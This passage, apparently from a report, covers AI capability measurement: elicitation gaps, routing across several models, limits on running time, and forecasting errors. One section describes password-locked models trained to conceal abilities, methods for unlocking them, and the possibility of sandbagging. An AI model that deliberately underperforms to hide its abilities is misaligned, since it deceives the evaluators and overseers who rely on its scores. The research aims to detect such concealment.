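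Fine-tuning may explain why the boundary moved most in mathematics. The base models scored far below the boundary in mathematics and instruction-following but close to it on MMLU-Pro, so developers had more to gain from better fine-tuning in the first two areas. C doesn't include the compute used for fine-tuning, so this stage can raise a model's score without increasing its C.

Zhang and colleagues say the true boundary could be above their estimate if a model family or training recipe does better with the same compute but is rare in their data. Suppose a better recipe adds 15 points at every level of compute, but only 1% of the models use it. The 98th percentile will hardly change, although any developer could adopt the recipe. If most developers do adopt it, later models will exceed the old boundary, showing that the estimate was too low. Researchers would then need to estimate the boundary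 again, which Zhang and colleagues found they could usually do for about 20% of the cost of testing every model.

Weak elicitation that lowers every model's score is as hard to detect here as in a capability index, because later models tested in the same way will still fit the boundary. Checking the boundary against later scores can show whether it missed progress, but won't reveal ability that the tests have never elicited.

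### The best model for each question

The capability boundary describes what one model can score. Someone who can use several models may do better, because the models make different mistakes. Fowler and colleagues estimated how much better, using 21 models, 16 benchmarks and ten runs of each model on every question. Their main result is that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that sells model routing, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well. They therefore have a commercial interest in a large figure, but their paper gives enough detail to test the one they report.

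The figure combines two kinds of choice, and a small example can show them separately. The percentages for models A and B are their chances of answering each question correctly.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Better model for each question | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| One answer from each, perfect judge | 92% | 86% | 89% |
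| Ten answers from each, perfect judge | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To get 85%, someone must know in advance which model is better at each question. The last two rows instead require a judge that looks at all the answers and picks a correct one whenever there is one. The judged result for a question is one minus the chance that every answer is wrong. With one answer from each model to question 1, that is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 92%.

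Fowler and colleagues compared these choices with the best single model on each benchmark. The last column of the table below is calculated from the average accuracies.

| | Average accuracy | Fewer errors, as reported | Fewer errors, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% | | |
| Best model for each question | 88.8% | 54% | 36% |
| One answer from all 21, perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% | 53% |
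| Ten answers from all 21, perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% | 73% |

The reported reductions are larger because Fowler and colleagues calculated a percentage for each benchmark and then averaged the 16 percentages, which gives a lot of weight to benchmarks that are nearly solved. On a C++ programming test, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, or 86% fewer errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, accuracy rose by about twice as many points, from 40.8% to 49.0%, but errors fell by only 14%. Both ways of averaging are legitimate, but the other is closer to what a user with an even mix of these tasks would notice.

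### How much of the 54% is luck?

Choosing the model that appears best on each question also selects lucky results. Fowler and colleagues tried to remove this effect by calculating the apparent gain with different numbers of runs and extrapolating to an unlimited number. They concluded that the uncorrected figures overstated accuracy by only 1.2% on average. The largest correction was on BigCodeBench, a programming test, where accuracy fell from 53.6% to 49.1%.

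A small correction is plausible because most models got a given question right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, which leaves little room for luck. But the extrapolation is uncertain. In the paper's simulations, the error followed a simple pattern only after about 50 runs. With just ten runs, the fit required a more flexible curve with five adjustable parameters.

Luck can matter far more when the models are nearly the same. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each version tried 240 geometry problems 16 times, and a problem counted as solved if the version got it right at least 10% of the time. Picking the best version for each problem appeared to raise the share of problems solved by 11.3 percentage points over the best single version.

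They then shuffled the right and wrong answers to each problem among the five versions, which removed any real differences between them. The average gap was still 9.6 points. With 64 new attempts per version, the apparent gap shrank to 5.8 points, and the gap after shuffling was 4.7. A small real advantage may remain, because with 16 attempts their tests would have missed a true gap of about 5 points half the time.

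This result shows that an apparent gain from combining models means little until someone has measured how much of it could be due to luck. It does not refute Fowler and colleagues, whose 21 models came from nine developers and so were more likely to differ.

### Can anyone collect the gain?

Even a real gain from having several models is useful only if someone can tell in advance which one to ask. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested this with eight small models on four benchmarks. The share of questions that at least one model answered correctly was 10 to 31 percentage points higher than the best single model's score. The best practical router, which picks a model for each question, recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that difference. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so some of the difference probably came from lucky guesses that no router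 could predict. But the router recovered the smallest share, 7.5%, on the fourth, a set of arithmetic word problems without answer choices.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with ten routing methods, 33 models and 21 datasets. Several methods, including a commercial router, did not reliably beat the best single model. The leading methods did about as well as always using the best model for each dataset, which suggests that they mostly learn to distinguish broad subjects such as mathematics and programming. When at most three of 20 small models could answer a question, two leading routers picked one of those models only about a quarter of the time.

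The 54% is therefore a limit for a router with perfect foresight. Better routers may get closer to it, but some of the differences between models may be impossible to predict from the question alone.

### What the 82% assumes

The 82% figure requires 210 answers to every question and, as Fowler and colleagues state, assumes a judge that is free and never wrong. Even with a free judge, the average cost per question rises from about 17 cents to $9.34, or 55 times as much. They expect cheaper versions to be possible, for example by asking one model at a time and stopping at the first correct answer, but that also requires a judge that can recognise one.

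A perfect judge also counts lucky guesses as successes. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, one answer from each of the 21 models gave a reported accuracy of 100%. But 21 independent random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time. The result is almost no evidence about what the models know, because a judge who can always pick the right option could answer the questions without them.

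Real judges make mistakes, and generating more answers does not necessarily make up for them. Suppose each answer to a hard question has a 10% chance of being right. A judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the user picks one of the accepted answers at random.

| Number of answers | Perfect judge | Judge that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
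| 100 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Wrong answers are nine times as common as right ones here, so half of the answers the imperfect judge accepts are wrong. Collecting more answers makes the judge more likely to accept at least one, but does not change the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong.

Judges can be much less accurate than this. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) used an AI model to grade answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared its grades with the answer key. The judge's scores were 11 to 24 points too low, partly because a length limit had cut off 65% of the answers and the judge marked unfinished answers down. On a medical test, it overrated the two largest models by about 6 points. A better set-up would probably reduce these errors, but the 82% assumes a perfect judge.

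The assumption is most reasonable for programming, where a user can run the code. On BigCodeBench, the best single model solved 35.8% of the problems, while the 210 answers included a working program for 77.5%. Guessing is very unlikely to produce a working program, so unless the tests were weak, this is good evidence that the models can sometimes solve many problems that the best one usually fails. A developer who has thorough tests could use some of that ability today by paying for more attempts. Without such tests, the developer would have no easy way to find the programs that work.

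## How much capability do ordinary tests leave unseen?

A model might score higher if testers ran it differently, so its test score is a lower bound on its latent capability. The gap between the two varies a great deal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the usual limits on running time for six models. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on two hard benchmarks, but by 1.3 points or less on three others.

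### Why a score is a lower bound

Let E be the set of all possible ways to run a model, and T the few that testers try. If s(e) is the model's true success rate when someone runs it in way e, then

highest s(e) in T ≤ highest s(e) in E

Luck and leaked questions aside, a model's best score across the methods tried so far is a lower bound on its latent capability. Trying another method can raise that best score but never lower it. A success therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails with one method may still succeed with another.

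Suppose a model's true success rates with three prompts are 40%, 44% and 43%. A fourth prompt gives 43%, and the testers conclude that the model's limit is about 44%. When they let the model run its own code, it scores 61%. The earlier results levelled off because the testers had run out of useful prompts, not because the model had reached its limit.

An upper bound needs a further argument. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses one such argument, that if testers put more labour and skill into a model than any user will, users are unlikely to get much more out of it. The resulting bound applies to what people will achieve with the model, which may be well below its latent capability but is often what a regulator needs to know.

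### What each technique adds

Prompting works because a language model produces text that fits what came before. A few solved examples show it what kind of answer to give, and a request to reason step by step lets it build on intermediate results. Details irrelevant to the question can also affect the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

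Average scores can hide how sensitive a model is to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, rewording the questions switched up to 23% of answers between right and wrong, but it usually changed a model's accuracy by less than 5 points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. When the models wrote their own paraphrases, they correctly answered some questions they had missed.

Tools make up for particular weaknesses. A model that sets up a calculation correctly but makes arithmetic mistakes will do better with a calculator. Agent software, called a scaffold, lets a model run commands, read the error messages and correct its work, so one mistake doesn't necessarily make it fail a long task.

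A model that runs for longer can check its answers and try other approaches. Testers can also run it several times, but then someone has to recognise the right answer.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. It can make a model do by default what it would otherwise have to be prompted to do, and can remove habits that no known prompt removes, such as refusing certain requests.

These gains are hard to compare because researchers measure them on different benchmarks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique lets a model trained with compute C match an ordinary model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts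 and mathematics. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
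| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| An agent called LATS | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
| A trained checker that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000.

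They relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also often narrow (a calculator does not help a model answer legal questions, for example), and nobody knew how they would combine. The figures also do not describe today's gap. Developers now train models to reason step by step, for instance, so an ordinary test already includes much of that gain.

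In another early comparison, METR found in 2024 that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agent tasks, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). That finding depends partly on what counts as a new version. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model further and releases the result has made a new version, but may also have elicited more from the old one.

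### What longer running time reveals

McFadyen and most of her colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models dating from May 2025 to March 2026. They measured running time by the number of tokens a model read and wrote, and ran five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. When a model's working text became too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue.

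| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
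| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the test had only 12 problems. A gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems.

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

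On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely changed even though the limit rose more than 600-fold. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or that the grading or software may have limited their scores. AISI thinks extra running time helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

McFadyen and colleagues counted successes in a way that makes some gains look larger than a user would find them. Models could submit many answers, and an attempt succeeded if any of them was right. In one condition, the software also showed the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. People with a hard question of their own usually don't have such feedback.

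Even the 8.3 points include right answers that a model may later have replaced with wrong ones. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, they generally kept a correct solution once they found it, so a user could benefit from the extra submissions. Without any feedback, these added 12.7 points, which an ordinary test with one submission would have missed.

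Splitting the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts also helped on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, ten attempts beat one long attempt only when the total reached about 9 million tokens, because each attempt needed a lot of work before it could succeed.

AISI found that the tokens a model needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In its cybersecurity tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

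Other tests of cyber skills give similar results. AISI and the security company Irregular concluded in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token limits for recent models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

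Newer models still benefit from larger budgets. FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 long machine-learning tasks published in October 2026, gives models money to spend on computing and data. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with a budget of $10, 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200. The weaker Kimi K3.1 Pro rose only from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200. Some of these gains go beyond elicitation in the usual sense, because in 28% of all attempts the models trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

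### Models with a known hidden ability

Testers usually can't tell how much capability they have missed, because they don't know the true ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Performance with the password gave them a known ceiling, which they then tried to reach without the password.

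They mainly used fine-tuning on demonstrations (examples of good answers). They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes rewarded answers more likely. They rewarded correct answers.

| Method | Where it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Nearly full recovery in programming and mathematics, often with very few examples | Explaining mistakes in code, where a clear gap remained |
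| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Better results than the weaker model's own | Often far below the ceiling, however many examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, given a good enough starting point | Mathematics, when the locked model started out very weak |

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a whole worked solution.

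Fine-tuning on one subject often restored performance in others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked them with different passwords. Training on tasks outside the locked subjects was much less effective, so testers need demonstrations reasonably close to the ability they are looking for.

Reinforcement learning can fail because a model has to produce some right answers before training can reward them. If a locked model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has only about a 6% chance of including a right answer. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this difficulty with a locked model that imitated one that was very bad at mathematics.

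These failures matter most for abilities that no person has. Nobody can write good demonstrations of them, and training on a weaker model's answers may recover only part of the ability. Reinforcement learning can still work if testers can recognise a right answer and the model sometimes finds one by itself.

The successes may also make real hidden abilities look easier to find than they are. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them, and a little more training can restore the original behaviour. A password lock may be such a wrapper. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with the lock from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data, but the amount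 was still small.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the lock stronger with circuit breaking, a method that changes a model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adjusts that activity directly, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from these models.

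Testers can sometimes recover part of a hidden ability without training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested both kinds of locked model and found that writing the first words of the model's answer restored some of the suppressed ability. Scores would also be too low if a model deliberately underperformed, and such a model might be harder to unlock than these, whose locks were designed by researchers.

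### Where elicitation ends and teaching begins

A useful definition of latent capability has to exclude abilities that the fine-tuning itself supplied. If unlimited fine-tuning counted as elicitation, a developer could train a model on medical textbooks for months and then claim that it had known medicine all along.

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could then look up the answers.

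The line is harder to draw for fine-tuning, and researchers have classified the same project differently. Davidson and colleagues count a 2022 project by Lewkowycz and colleagues, which fine-tuned a model on cleaned scientific text, among their enhancements that need little compute. The last row of their table above lists it with a gain of more than 67 on mathematics for 10% of the original training compute. Greenblatt and colleagues cite the same project as an example of fine-tuning that teaches new abilities.

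One approach is to limit how many parameters fine-tuning can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained only a small random subset of each model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

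At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 bytes, about two short sentences. That is far too little for a French dictionary, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. But 10,000 parameters can store 20,000 bytes, enough for roughly a thousand French words and their translations, so the last part of the improvement could include some new knowledge.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a model learns from the training data more directly. Before each training step, they record how poorly the model predicts the next correct answer. They then subtract the average error of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

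excess description length = Σ (ℓ_i − L)

Here ℓ_i is the error on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average error, both in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 50% has an error of 1 bit, and one that gives it about 93% has an error of 0.1 bits.

Suppose two models start by guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions, with an error of 1 bit per question, and both reach an error of 0.1 bits by the end of 1,000 training examples. The first reaches 0.1 after three examples, so its total error above the final level is 3 × 0.9, or 2.7 bits. The second improves steadily, so its error averages 0.45 bits above the final level, for a total of about 450 bits. The first probably had the ability already and needed only to find out what the task was, while the second had to learn much more from the data, but tests given only before and after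 training would score the two models the same.

*Bits That Count* applied this measure to tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability required orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform about as well. Often, a few bits from a single example were enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance. The pattern also depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge, which supports the interpretation.

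Researchers still need some judgement to interpret the measure. Donoway and colleagues note that some early improvement comes from learning the answer format rather than gaining an ability. A model may also know part of a subject and learn the rest during fine-tuning, so the total can fall anywhere between the two extremes. The method also requires correct answers to train on, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody knows how to demonstrate or check.

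For a practical estimate, testers can limit fine-tuning to a stated amount, such as 1% of the original training compute. The ceiling then depends partly on convention, but teams that use the same limit can estimate the same quantity.

### Has the gap shrunk?

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in late 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then became a standard part of training. Researchers disagree about whether this has reduced the elicitation gap.

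Those who think the gap has shrunk, or at least not grown, argue that developers now do much of the elicitation during training. A model that has practised on thousands of programming problems, with a reward for each success, has probably learned to use most of its programming ability. For tasks that are harder to grade, they propose assuming, as a rough limit, that better elicitation could bring the model to about the level it reaches on the tasks it practised. They accept that much more running time could improve results, perhaps by as much as 6 to 12 months of ordinary progress, but would often be too expensive.

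Others argue that developers replace models too quickly for anyone to explore them fully. Thousands of researchers spent years working with BERT, a language model from 2018, while a leading model today may be out of date within months. Reasoning models also showed that earlier training methods had left a lot of ability unused, and researchers may yet find another such method. Companies have also put far more effort into eliciting ability in programming than in less profitable tasks.

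The measurements partly support both sides. McFadyen and colleagues found that on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting their tokens among ten attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse that way than with one long attempt. Newer models also tended to gain less from repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they succeeded more often on the first try. These trends come from only six models, but they suggest that simple ways of improving a score now add less than they used to.

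Higher limits on running time show the opposite pattern, since AISI found that newer models gained more from them than older ones did. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Testers will therefore miss more and more capability if they keep the same limit for years, but may miss less than before if they raise it.

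The gap has probably shrunk for tasks like those used in reinforcement learning, if testers let models run long enough. There is much less evidence about other tasks. The 2025 experiments with small numbers of parameters found the same pattern in reasoning models, so fine-tuning could still improve at least some of them on particular tasks. We also can't tell from measuring known techniques how much an undiscovered one would add.

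### Academic papers that test older models

Many published tests use neither the best available models nor anything close to the best available elicitation. In an audit first released in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor examined papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. From 112,303 records, they identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in areas such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used Epoch's capability index to compare the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

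Among the 12,668 papers that could be compared this way, the median gap was 10.45 points on the public index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap between the models tested and the best public model is uncertain because most papers do not give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. If an estimated date is too late, the audit may compare the tested model with one that did not yet exist and overstate the gap. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was smaller, at 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so this figure may not be typical of the other papers. The usual paper tested a model weaker than the best public one by either figure.

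Many papers also left out details that readers need to judge the elicitation. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning mode was on. Yet about half of the abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor audited drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

These shortcomings can compound. If nine choices, such as an older model, a poor prompt and no tools, each kept 90% of the performance, together they would keep only 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor give a more extreme example in which about 12% of the performance remains, but some of its steps change the model as well as the elicitation. They also treat the losses as independent, although one good choice can make up for a bad one.

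The audit did not repeat any of the tests with better models, so it cannot show how many of the papers' conclusions were wrong. A paper may correctly report that an old model failed, and a newer model may fail too. But a reader who uses such a paper to judge what AI could do at the time will usually underestimate it, partly because of weak elicitation and partly because the researchers tested an old model.

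## Have trend-based forecasts of AI come out too low?

Most forecasts that extended past trends in AI capability have been too low since 2024, some of them far too low. They were low mainly because progress sped up, so their errors are weak evidence on whether testers had misjudged the models of the time. Some forecasts were too high, including two for the same software benchmark.

### A wrong level or a wrong trend

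A forecast can fail because it starts from a wrong estimate of what today's models can do (*level error*) or uses a wrong estimate of how fast capability will rise (*trend error*).

Suppose a model's true time horizon is four hours. Forecasters expect horizons to double every six months, so they multiply the measured horizon by four to predict next year's.

| | Measured now | Forecast for next year | Measured next year | True horizon next year |
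|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, growth as expected | 4 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Weak tests, growth as expected | 2 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Good tests, doubling every four months | 4 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| Weak tests that become good, growth as expected | 2 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

If the tests are always weak, the forecast is exactly right even though testers see only half of what the models can do. So an accurate forecast doesn't rule out a level error.

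In the last two rows, the measured result is twice the forecast. The forecasters misjudged the trend in one case and the level in the other, but readers can't tell which is which from the forecast and the result alone. Testers would have to run the old model on the new tests to find out. If its measured horizon rose from two hours to four, the original estimate of its level was too low.

### Forecasting agents from chatbot ratings

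In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how AI agents would score on three benchmarks at the start of 2026. They worked in two steps:

rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Its Elo system, borrowed from chess, turns these choices into a rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the S-shaped curve to every model they had, assuming the link between ratings and scores is the same for all of them.

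They chose this method after comparing six on past data. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict newer models' scores on six other benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points with Elo ratings, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. A summary of each model's benchmark scores did slightly better than Elo, at 8.2, but some leading models lacked the scores it needed, while nearly all had Elo ratings. Some of these trials looked only about two months ahead, so they were weak evidence about a forecast for the following January.

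Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low forecast, they gave 17 models the same simple scaffold, with a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the high forecast, they added results from public leaderboards, where other teams had built more elaborate scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

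| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

They expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March 2026 with high elicitation, but not until January 2028 with low elicitation. A forecaster who treated the simple scaffold's results as the models' limit would therefore have predicted this milestone almost two years too late, even with the right growth rate.

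The two Cybench forecasts are much closer together. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because few people had yet tried to get the most out of models on that test, so the 66% may underestimate what strong elicitation could achieve. They made no high forecast for RE-Bench because the scores came from METR, which had not put much effort into elicitation. Their 95% interval for when agents would match the RE-Bench expert ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that few outcomes could have contradicted it.

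On SWE-Bench Verified, the high forecast was too high. The leading entries on the leaderboard that Xu and colleagues examined in 2026 scored 79.2%, about 8 points below the high forecast for January. If the leaders reached that score only after January, the best score in January was lower and the forecast missed by even more. The low forecast is harder to judge, since it was for a simple scaffold and the leaderboard includes elaborate ones.

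Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they did not allow for reasoning models. One possible reason the forecasts came out too high instead is that their curve rises towards 100%, which is too high a limit if some of the tasks are faulty. Another is that leaderboard scores had risen partly through better scaffolds, and the forecast assumed that those gains would continue at the same pace.

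### Who expected too little

A broader review suggests that underestimates were much more common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events).

| Question | Forecast | Result |
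|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

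Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most forecasters. He expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, so the 94% still came more than three years earlier than he had forecast. He did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of six hours was still on track in October. The last two rows of the table show how much people use AI and pay for it, which can change even if models' abilities don't.

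The largest miss was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

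By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, although they tend to follow an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, the improvement that takes a model from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to about 18%, but someone counting points would expect 12%. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

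The compromise was reasonable. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 7-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 32-fold. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is about 15-fold, which is roughly half the actual growth if the fast trend continues and twice the actual growth if the slow one returns. Progress stayed on the fast trend, so the forecasts were too low, but the same compromise made in many similar situations might have been right on average.

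Dozens of low forecasts are also weaker evidence of a bias than dozens of independent errors would be, because forecasts of mathematics, programming and time horizons all depended on whether the same speed-up would continue. When it did, many forecasters were wrong together.

### Which forecasts to count

A different set of forecasts can lead to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the public predictions about AI that it considers the loudest. By September 2026, it had graded five of its 11 predictions, and only one of those had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract attention, so a list of the loudest ones will include many that are too optimistic. Todd's list relies more on numerical forecasts for particular benchmarks,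 many of them made by people with no product to sell.

The date of a review also affects which errors it can count. If a forecaster predicts 32% for the end of 2026 and the record reaches 94% in September, the forecast is already too low, but a forecast of 99% can't be shown to be too high until the end of the year. Todd published his review in October, so it could include underestimates for December 2026 but not most of the overestimates. For example, his own median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies, which he thinks may prove too high, could not yet be judged.

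Some forecasts of very fast progress have already proved too high. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled plausible arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, the best SWE-Bench Verified score reaches 85% by the end of August. A reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that it was still 75%. Todd cites an estimate that progress has since been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

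*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmark forecasts can also look too high when compared with ordinary work. Whether benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected is a separate question.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's time horizons allow a cleaner test, because anyone could extend the trend it published in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the pace might have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024.

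The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Extending the long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, by 20 months gives about seven hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so the long-run trend was too low by a factor of almost four. A doubling every four months would have given 32 hours, which is slightly too high.

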